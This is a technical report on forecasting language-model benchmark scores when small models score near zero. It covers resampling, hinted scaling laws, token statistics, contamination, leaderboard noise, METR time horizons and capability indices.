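Fitting a scaling law requires measurable pass rates, but the small models that are cheap to train often score at or near zero on hard benchmarks. To work around this, forecasters can draw far more samples, make the problems easier in a controlled way, or replace pass/fail marks with a score based on the model's token probabilities.

### What a score of zero rules out

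Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each problem in a 128-problem benchmark on any given attempt. With ten samples per problem, the tester draws 1,280 answers, and there is an 88% chance (0.9999^1,280) that all of them are wrong. A model that can never solve any of the problems would also score zero. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the first model, the tester would need about 30,000 answers, or 234 per problem.

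A score of zero still sets an upper limit. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. If all n samples fail, the 95% upper limit is the success probability at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the pass rate is almost exactly 3/n for large n. After 1,280 failures the limit is 0.23%, so the tester should report "below 0.23%" instead of "0%".

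Pooling the samples is safe here for the fixed-benchmark target. If some problems are easier than others, getting only failures is less likely at the same average p, so the true limit can only be lower. Pooling can make the limit too low for the population target. If a model always solves 1% of the wider class of problems and never solves the rest, a random set of 128 problems has a 28% chance of including none that it can solve. The limit for the wider class therefore uses the number of problems instead of the number of samples, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or 2.3%. Taking more samples per problem cannot lower this limit without an assumption about how difficulty is distributed.

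A score of zero does little to constrain a trend line. Most of the compute laws use −ln(p), where p is the pass rate, and a pass rate below 0.23% means only that this value is above 6.1. Several such scores in a row are compatible with a steep curve, a shallow one or no improvement at all.

### Sampling until a set number of successes

A tester can keep sampling each problem until r answers have passed and record the number of samples, K, instead of fixing that number in advance. Easy problems need only a few samples, and most of the samples go to hard ones. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models under the name PassUntil.

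They estimate p as r/K and prove that this is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed K most probable. It is not unbiased. The last sample is always a success, because that is when sampling stops, and counting it inflates the estimate. The unbiased version leaves that sample out of both counts:

estimated p = (r − 1) / (K − 1)

If the third success comes on sample 5,001, r/K gives 0.06% and the unbiased estimate is 0.04%.

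*Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites a proof that when r is at least 3, the mean squared error of the unbiased estimate, divided by p², is below 1/(r − 2) for any p. The table applies this result to a problem with a success probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Successes required (r) | Average of r/K, as a multiple of p | Relative error of the unbiased estimate | Average number of samples |
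|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | No usable estimate | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.0 | No guarantee | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Below 100% | 30,000 |
| 6 | 1.2 | Below 50% | 60,000 |
| 27 | 1.04 | Below 20% | 270,000 |
| 102 | 1.01 | Below 10% | 1,020,000 |

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save compute, but r/K is worst at these values. At r = 1, the bias also depends on p. The estimate is on average 2.6 times too high when p is 0.1 and 9.2 times too high when p is 0.0001. A trend based on these estimates would be too flat because the weakest models' scores would be inflated by the largest factor.

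A tester who also wants a stated confidence level needs more successes. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) proves that, with 95% confidence, its stopping rule puts r/K within 50% of the true p after 52 successes and within 20% after 236. These numbers are conservative, but they hold for every p.

With the stopping rule, the tester does not need to know p beforehand, and testing stops after about 54 samples on a problem with p = 0.5. The rule does not reduce the number of samples a hard problem needs. A fixed 270,000 samples would measure the problem in the table about as precisely as waiting for 27 successes.

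### The PassUntil forecast on HumanEval

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They capped sampling at 10,000 answers per HumanEval problem. Two problems from the code series show why heavy sampling helps:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
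| Easier problem | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
| Harder problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

The harder problem's measured success probability rises 13-fold over the last three models, but with only a handful of samples it would probably have been zero at every size. The unrounded values are all whole multiples of 1/1,600, which r/K cannot produce when r is 1 or 2. They appear to come from a fixed 1,600 samples per problem, in which case the bias of r/K does not affect them.

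The team predicted the performance of the 2.4-billion-parameter model using the power law for −ln(p), with model size in place of compute. They fitted the law to the six smaller models, once to the average score and once to each problem separately. Date Understanding consists of questions about calendar dates, and Emoji Movie consists of naming the film that a row of emojis describes.

| Test | Actual score | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
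|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting each problem separately worked better than fitting the average score in three of the four cases. The average mostly reflects the easy problems, whose scores level off as the hard ones begin to rise.

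The first row is the paper's headline result, a relative error of 0.05%. Some of that accuracy is luck, because even 1,600 samples on each of 164 problems would leave a sampling error of a few hundredths of a point in the actual score, about ten times the gap between forecast and result. The relative error on Emoji Movie was 19%. The extrapolation was also short, since the target had only about 2.5 times the training compute of the largest model in the fit.

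These forecasts also needed more than sampling, because some HumanEval problems had too few non-zero scores to fit a curve. For those problems, the team predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relation between loss and pass rate on easier problems. This assumes that the same relation holds on the hard ones.

The method can fail when small models need too many samples to produce a success. On three of eight pattern-copying tasks, the smallest models produced none within the cap of 100,000 samples per question. The method can also fail when performance doesn't follow the power law. On the other five tasks, performance improved faster with size than the power law predicts, so a straight-line extrapolation from the small models would have been too low.

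The last is a flaw in the grader. A grader that accepts one wrong answer in 10,000 doubles the measured pass rate of a model whose true pass rate is 1 in 10,000. Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 Emoji Movie problems because each film's title was a common word, such as "it", that any model might write by accident. Large and small models had passed those problems at similar rates.

### Making the benchmark easier by degrees

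Van Adrichem and colleagues give the models part of the solution instead. A hint level, H, sets how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tested three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 70% of the words are missing.
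- Logit mixing changes how the model writes. At each step the program adds H times a stronger "teacher" model's scores for the possible next tokens to the model's own scores, then samples from the result.

For truncation and masking, the team removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model could not copy it.

On the Delphi ladder, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K without help. With half the words of a solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7%, and the scores rise steadily with compute. One formula then describes all the models at all the hint levels:

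score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−(u + v · log₁₀C + w · H))))

This is the logistic curve from the start of the report with a few additions. A and B are its upper and lower limits, and F is a floor for models that have not begun to improve. Compute and hints enter the curve through the sum v · log₁₀C + w · H, so they can substitute for each other at a fixed rate. If v is 2 and w is 4, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as training with ten times the compute. A small model's score with a hint therefore predicts a larger model's score without one.

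To make a forecast, the team fits the formula to the small models at every hint level, sets H to 0 and enters the large model's compute. With logit mixing and models of at most 10^20 FLOP, the forecast for the 10^23 FLOP model came within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. The team repeated this with nine different sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points, and the largest, 6.6 points, came from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

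These results needed more than one training run per size. With only the original run at each level of compute, the average error was 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking did less well on their own. When extrapolating more than tenfold on Delphi, one gave forecasts that were much too high and the other much too low. The team averaged the two, which worked, but their errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

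The other tests used released model families, with model size in place of compute, on AIME and on 176 very hard, expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Across all families and benchmarks, the hinted laws had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted to unhinted scores. In the main comparisons, the average of truncation and masking was more accurate than the unhinted curve in 17 of 19 cases. Developers did not train each family as a ladder with a single recipe, so some of the remaining error may come from differences in how the models were trained.

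### Why the unhinted curve misses in both directions

The paper reports two apparently conflicting results for the ordinary logistic curve on Delphi. The curve overshoots the larger models when it is fitted to the three smallest, but falls 13 points short of the largest model when it is fitted to all the models up to 10^20 FLOP.

Van Adrichem and colleagues explain that scores near zero barely constrain the curve. The next table shows how small changes in the scores change the forecast. The scores are invented but lie within the range of the small Delphi models' scores, and the curve runs from 0 to 100%.

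| Score at 3 × 10^18 FLOP | Score at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | Forecast at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 3% |

Adding one or two models to the fit can change a forecast from too high to too low. For the Qwen2.5 family, the curve fitted to scores without hints predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored about 12%.

More sampling would not have helped much on Delphi. The team drew about 49,000 unhinted answers at each level of compute below the largest, enough to measure a score of 1% to within about 0.05 points on those problems. But differences of half a point at this level may be unrelated to the skill that later improves sharply. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, so some of these passes are probably lucky guesses. The hinted law allows for such guesses with its floor, which came out at 2.5%. The ordinary curve has no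 floor, so small differences in the rate of lucky guesses set its slope.

### Hints that carry no information

Not every way of making a benchmark easier helps a forecast. Suppose the program hands the model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets it work alone. The score is then

H + (1 − H) · p

At H = 0.5, a model that never succeeds scores 50%, and one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts scores 50.005%. The hint raises both scores but doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that if the hinted score depends only on H and the unhinted score, no forecast based on hinted scores can beat the best forecast based on unhinted scores. A useful hint must reveal differences between models that all score zero without it.

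The team also treated extra attempts as a hint, fitting the same law to pass@k with H = log₂k. These forecasts were generally better than those from the unhinted curve but worse than those from truncation and masking.

Logit mixing can also inflate the scores of smaller models. Among the Qwen2.5 models on AIME, the smaller ones scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. Their next-token scores were flatter, so the same teacher weight had more influence on what they wrote. Rescaling the teacher's scores to match each model's cut the forecast error for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team chose this correction after seeing the problem.

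Hints also help to rank weak models. The team ranked seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and took the true order from 4,096 unhinted answers per problem. One hinted answer per problem matched that order as well as about five unhinted ones. But a uniform guess on AIME is right 0.1% of the time, so the order of the weakest two or three models may reflect how they guess more than how well they reason.

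### Starting a coding agent near the end

Models with only pretraining usually score zero on SWE-bench Verified because they cannot operate the tools, whatever they know about code. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the weaker model part of a strong agent's successful run as a hint. They replay the run and rerun the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. The weaker model receives everything up to that point and has K attempts to finish the task.

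They applied this to ten base models and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished products built on them. With runs from a different coding benchmark and K = 16, the rank correlation was 0.952, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was similar, at 0.964, for the probability that each base model gave to the decisive step itself. For HumanEval scores, it was −0.394.

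More attempts did not always raise the correlation. When the replayed runs came from SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 0.988 at K = 16 to 0.906 at K = 32 because the strongest models were solving most of the tasks. Ten models are also too few to separate correlations this close. The method shows which base model is likely to make the better agent, but not what score that agent will reach.

### Scoring token probabilities on expert solutions

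A model that cannot write a solution may still assign a high probability to the correct next step when given the steps before it. Patel and colleagues use this idea in the 80 statistics they compute from expert solutions.

Each of the 80 combines a measure, such as whether the expert's token was the model's first choice, with a rule for weighting the tokens. Suppose the model's first choice matches a four-token solution at every token except the third. With equal weights, the agreement is 75%. If the third token is rare and has a weight of 0.9, while the others have 0.1 each, the agreement is 0.3/1.2, or 25%. The weighting matters because most tokens in a solution are easy to predict whether or not the model understands the problem.

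In the ranking test, 18 models from six families read solutions to six difficult benchmarks, including AIME 2025. The team learned how to combine the statistics from four benchmarks and then ranked the models on the other two. These are the average rank correlations with the models' true scores:

| Basis for the ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
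| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

The improvement comes from combining the statistics, which takes benchmark scores for other models or other tasks. No one statistic was best everywhere.

In a further test, the team trained tiny models on each of 25 collections of text to predict which collection would produce the best billion-parameter model. The predictions put over 85% of pairs of collections in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Predicting as accurately from the tiny models' own benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. But this test, like the team's 18-fold extrapolation, used multiple-choice benchmarks.

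On the difficult reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the statistics. When they extrapolated over about four times the training, their predictions were off by an average of 3% of each statistic's range. This shows the statistics change smoothly, but a forecaster still has to convert them into a pass rate.

Converting loss to score is the least reliable step when every small model scores near zero, because there are no successes to calibrate it. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this approach on the Delphi models, predicting the loss on GSM8K solutions from compute and then the score from the loss. When they fitted the second step to small models, it gave an almost flat line at zero, and the forecasts for the largest model were 16 to 24 points off. Adding 11 stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, though a developer training the strongest model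 yet would have no stronger models to add. Long-range forecasts were still poor because the score changes steeply with loss near the largest Delphi model, so a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the score.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Assumed link to unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling until r successes | A grader that almost never accepts a wrong answer | About r/p samples per problem | The law that fits very low pass rates continues to hold at higher ones |
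| Truncation or masking | Correct solutions with the answer removed | Samples at every hint level | Hints and compute trade at a fixed rate |
| Logit mixing | A stronger teacher with the same vocabulary, and both models' next-token scores | Running two models together | The same, with one teacher suiting every model |
| Token statistics | Expert solutions and the model's token probabilities | One pass over each solution | Agreement with the expert rises in step with success |

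Sampling until success is the most direct of these methods because it measures the pass rate itself. It suits small models on tasks where a program can check answers with little compute, and it works through a hosted service that returns only text. It becomes impractical when the pass rate falls to around one in 100,000, or at higher pass rates for agents whose runs take hours.

Truncation and masking also work through a hosted service, but they can require many samples. The Delphi experiments used about 98,000 answers per model for each method. Both methods also need a correct solution to every problem. The 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam include only those for which the team could get a correct solution from an existing model, so the test provides little evidence about problems that no current model can solve.

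Token statistics need by far the least compute and work well for choosing between models or training sets, but they forecast pass rates poorly unless some models in the comparison already succeed. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested models that scored near zero, ranking them by loss on the reference solutions did worse than ranking them by either hinted or unhinted sampling. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did no better than chance.

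Researchers can also use the methods to check one another. If a hinted law predicts that the next model on the ladder will pass 3% of problems unaided, they can test this with a few thousand ordinary samples, long before anyone pays for the largest run. Any backtest should start from models that score as close to zero as those in the real forecast, because extending a trend from 5% to 10% does not show that a method can find one at 0.01%.

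## Reading score trends across released models

Most forecasters don't have a series of models trained with the same recipe, so they plot published scores for released models against release date. Developers often keep training compute secret, and they choose their own prompts, scaffolds, token budgets and number of attempts. The slope of such a plot therefore combines the effects of better models, better scaffolds, larger budgets and changes in what developers choose to report.

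### Reporting the best result

Suppose a developer runs a model ten times and publishes the highest score. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as is typical on SWE-bench Verified, and the noise is normally distributed, the published score will on average be 2.3 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the mean. The excess is 0.8 points for the best of two runs and 3.8 for the best of 100. If last year's score came from a single run and this year's is the best of ten, the plot will show an average gain of 2.3 points even if the two models are equally good.

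Choosing the best of several scaffolds or prompts is different, because some are better than others. If ten configurations have true scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each run adds noise of 1.5, the highest observed score is about 5.2 points above the average configuration. About 4.1 of those points would remain if that configuration were run again, and the rest is luck. A developer can remove the luck by rerunning the chosen configuration and publishing the new score.

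Test configuration can affect scores far more than noise does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with OpenAI's own harness (the program that runs the test). Simon Willison points out that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness, which discards the reasoning that OpenAI's harness keeps between requests. Using the default harness for older models and OpenAI's for Astra would therefore add about 37 points to the apparent improvement.

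Plotting only record scores also introduces selection bias across models. If ten equally able models came out one after another, each with run-to-run noise of 1.5 points, the record would still rise by 2.3 points on average. This effect is small next to a real trend of 30 points a year, but it could account for most of an apparent trend of three points a year.

### Test problems in the training data

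A model may have seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training, which researchers call contamination. If it has memorised a share m of the answers and would solve a share s of the other problems unaided, its score is

m + (1 − m) · s

Memorising 10% of a benchmark's answers raises a model's score from 40% to 46%, but raises a score of 90% only to 91%. Equal exposure across models therefore flattens a trend measured in percentage points. In practice, newer models are often more likely to have been trained on an old benchmark, which steepens the trend.

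Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on AIME 2025 by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on MATH-500, an older set that could have been in every model's training data. They fitted a straight line between the log-odds of the two scores, with an extra term for models released after the AIME problems appeared in February 2025. If those models had been trained on the problems, their AIME scores should be higher than expected from their MATH-500 scores. Across 90 models, the extra term was positive but not significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible.

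There is a stronger clue for SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of a bug report alone. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on repositories they had not seen. The gap suggests that the models were familiar with the SWE-bench Verified codebases, though the unseen repositories may also have been harder. Liu and colleagues found no sign that leading agents do better on tasks from older code changes, which would have had longer to enter training data.

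A benchmark's owner can test for leaks directly by withholding some problems from a model's developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished research-level mathematics problems, and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in its hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. A leak would produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 20 withheld problems in the hardest part, the test there could detect only a large leak.

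### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

That hardest part, Tier 4, went from almost entirely unsolved to almost solved in 14 months. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). The table gives some of the leading scores since then. The June and September 2026 figures come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, whose table Vellum reproduces.

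| Model released | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning it has too little room left to show progress. Later that month, according to LLM Reference, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 100% in a run by Epoch AI. A model with a true success rate of 93% on problems of this kind could also solve all 41, so a perfect score does not distinguish it from a model that never fails.

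The early scores in the series are just as coarse. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems across both. Its pass@1 was therefore 13% and its pass@2 was 17%, a difference about as large as the gap between some successive record scores.

A forecaster in March 2026 could have drawn a straight line in percentage points from o4-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro. The line rises by about three points a month and gives about 55% for September, but it also passes 100% in late 2027 and is below zero for dates before 2025. A logistic curve through the same two scores stays between 0% and 100% and gives about 67% for September. It assumes that the odds of passing grow by a constant factor each month and that the score will approach 100% in the same way that it left zero, but scores plotted by release date need not follow either pattern.

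Both forecasts were far below the 97.6% that Astra reached, probably in part because of errors in the benchmark. If the grader rejects the right answer to a share w of the problems, no model can score more than 1 − w by solving problems correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 were private and the grader had rejected the right answer to each, a perfect model would have scored 29 of 48, or 60%.

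If the logistic curve has that ceiling, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, and the forecast for September rises from 67% to about 88% of the sound problems. This is the extreme case, since correct answers to some flawed problems may still have been accepted. The early scores were all far below the ceiling, so nobody could have estimated it from them.

Errors in the answer key can also look like limits of the models. *AI in math* summarizes an October 2025 report in which Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the problems in the easier tiers at least once, and judged that less than 70% were within their reach. That estimate came before the audit, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers in the key.

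Scores from before and after the problems were revised are not directly comparable. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 successes were all on sound problems. On the new set of 41, the same model would score 44% if it failed all 12 corrected problems and 73% if it solved them all. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores did rise across the board. The rise in the table from 38% in March to 88% in June therefore reflects both better models and a corrected test. A forecaster should fit separate trends to the two versions, or rerun several earlier models on the new one.

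The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists smaller changes that had already altered the old series. In November 2025, Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens and reran a selection of recent, strong ones. In January 2026, it fixed the statement of one problem and retested only models that had scored above 10%. Both decisions saved money, but they could only help the newer models, so they may have steepened the trend. Faults in the developers' services also affected the scores. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts never completed and counted as failures, which could have lowered its score by up to six points.

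### Who leads SWE-bench Verified?

Liu and colleagues audited the public SWE-bench leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026, using every submission's published result on every task. The 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified date from 2023 to 2025. The top two each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2%. Both solve 378 of the same tasks, and each solves 18 that the other misses.

The audit compared neighbours in the ranking using McNemar's test, which ignores tasks on which both agents had the same result. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any remaining task. The top two disagree on 36 tasks, so a significant difference at the 5% level would need a split of at least 25 to 11, a lead of 14 tasks or 2.8 points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed significantly, and a typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks while their totals differed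 by one.

These results do not prove that neighbouring entries are equal, and they leave out run-to-run noise because each entry is a single run. The leaderboard is still useful for trends. When Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after correction for the number of tests. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. A rise over several years is well supported, but the date on which one agent overtook another is often arbitrary.

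The leaders are hard to separate because they solve mostly the same problems. All of the top ten solve 285 tasks and none solves 51 others, so only 164 tasks can distinguish them. Removing the tasks that the leaders share widens the score range of the top thirty from 8.8 points to 18.7, but it still doesn't separate any adjacent models, because those tasks already had no effect on the statistical test. Adding more tasks of the same kind is also impractical, since separating a typical pair of leaders with unequal scores would take about 26,000.

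The entries are also a poor record of model progress. One model's score varied by up to 29.8 points across scaffolds, and only 46% of the entries name a single model in a usable form. An entry's scaffold name and model can also refer to different systems on different dates. One team submitted the same scaffold name and model three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

### Task length as a common scale

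Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, so a long trend has to combine several. METR does this by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

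METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for each agent, the team fits a logistic curve to success against human task time. With time on a log scale, the curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^s

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with a horizon of four hours and an s of 0.86. It succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks, and its success rate is 80% at 48 minutes. Easy and hard tasks both help to fix the curve, so no single benchmark has to cover the whole range.

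In November 2026, METR reported that models' abilities in AI research and development are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A forecaster can calculate a doubling time from any two horizons. For example, if the best model's horizon rose from 1 hour to 27 hours over 20 months, it would have doubled 4.75 times, or once every 4.2 months.

Noise in pass rates can shift such an estimate. Suppose a lucky set of long tasks raises the agent's success rate at four hours from 50% to 60%. With the same s, its estimated horizon rises from 4 hours to 6.4, an error of about two-thirds of a doubling. A chance error of 10 points is typical when only 25 tasks lie near the horizon. If an overestimate of that size occurred at the end of the 20 months, the estimated doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of the true 4.2.

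The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one in January, the doubling time over the whole period rose only from 195.8 to 196.5 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165.3 to 130.8 days, which raises annual growth from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. The new figure is just inside the original estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

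The longest tasks cause the most problems for trend estimates. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a METR (2026) progress report, and the January set had few tasks that the newest models failed. An estimated horizon beyond the longest tasks depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Human times for very long tasks are also often estimates. If those estimates are double the true times while the short tasks are timed correctly, the strongest models' horizons are inflated and the trend is too steep.

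The tasks are also mainly software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that models may soon replace many knowledge workers. Knowledge work includes a much wider range of tasks than METR samples, and the published intervals do not account for this difference.

### One ability scale for many benchmarks

Human time is not the only way to link tests. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a:

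expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (θ − d)))

The links between benchmarks come from models tested on more than one. Suppose model X scored 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, model Y was tested only on the new one and scored 50%, and a is 1 for both benchmarks. The log-odds of 10% are −2.2 and those of 50% are zero, so Y is 2.2 units more able than X. X's log-odds on the old benchmark are 2.2, so Y's should be 4.4 there, or a score of 98.8%. If the new benchmark has 41 problems, chance variation in X's score on it is enough to make the link uncertain by about 0.5 units. Testing more models on both benchmarks would reduce this error.

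A benchmark gives the most precise estimates for models whose ability is close to its difficulty. When Liu and colleagues fitted this kind of statistical model to the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the data carried 2.3 times as much information about a median agent as about one in the top ten. The estimates are therefore noisiest for the newest models, which have the most influence on a forecast.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Each trend is a straight line fitted to the models that set a record on release, 13 with reasoning and ten without.

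Epoch AI resamples the index 500 times, refits the lines each time, and adds the scatter of models around them to get a 90% interval for the next record-setting model. For 10 September 2026, the central value was 165.6 and the interval was 162.2 to 171.2. GPT-6 Astra, which was released that month and not included in the fit, scored 166. The forecast was close, but it extended the line by only three months. For 1 January 2027, the trend gives 170, with an interval of 166 to 176.

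A single model's score is much less certain than the slope. Claude Fable 5, the last model in the fit, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That implies a standard error of about two points, or seven weeks of progress at the current rate. Restricting the fit to models that set a record also adds the selection effect described earlier. Claude Opus 5 came out in July and scored 161.6, two points below the trend line, but it did not affect the slope because it did not set a record.

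The mix of benchmarks in an index can determine which model scores higher. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but trails it on the software index, 164 to 167. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index. A trend through the general index would therefore change if Epoch AI added several software benchmarks, even if every existing score stayed the same.

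Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. A claim that progress has sped up requires a scale on which each point always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Stretching the upper end of a scale keeps every ranking the same but can make steady progress look like acceleration. The comparison between 14 and 6 points a year is open to this objection because the statistical model determines the size of a point. The objection does not apply to forecasts that the next record will be about 170 or that some benchmark score will reach 90%, because these can be checked against later results on the same scale.

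### Upper-boundary curves over compute

Where training compute is known, a forecaster can again plot scores against it and still include models from many developers, as Zhang and colleagues did when they estimated attainable scores. They fit the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, because a curve fit to the highest scores would depend on outliers.

Their curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, with adjustable lower and upper limits. They fit it by minimizing a smoothed pinball loss, which adds 0.98 for each point by which a model lies above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it lies below. The total is lowest when about 2% of the models are above the curve, whereas ordinary least squares would draw the curve through the middle of the data.

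A curve is tested by counting how many later models exceed it. On the four benchmarks where the estimates held up, the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% from one period of a few months to the next. A related fit estimates the attainable score from model size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

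Estimating the curve does not require testing every model, which is expensive. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries for about 20% of the cost by choosing models that were informative about the curve's shape and spread across the range of compute.

Noise in measured scores biases an upper boundary upwards. If all the models at some level of compute had a true score of 50%, and their measured scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 98th percentile would be about 56%. The bias is larger on small benchmarks, so noise would raise a boundary fitted to AIME more than one fitted to MATH. Contamination has a similar effect, since a few models trained on the answers can determine where the boundary falls. With 100 models at one level of compute, only about two lie above the boundary, and it is worth rerunning those two before trusting it.
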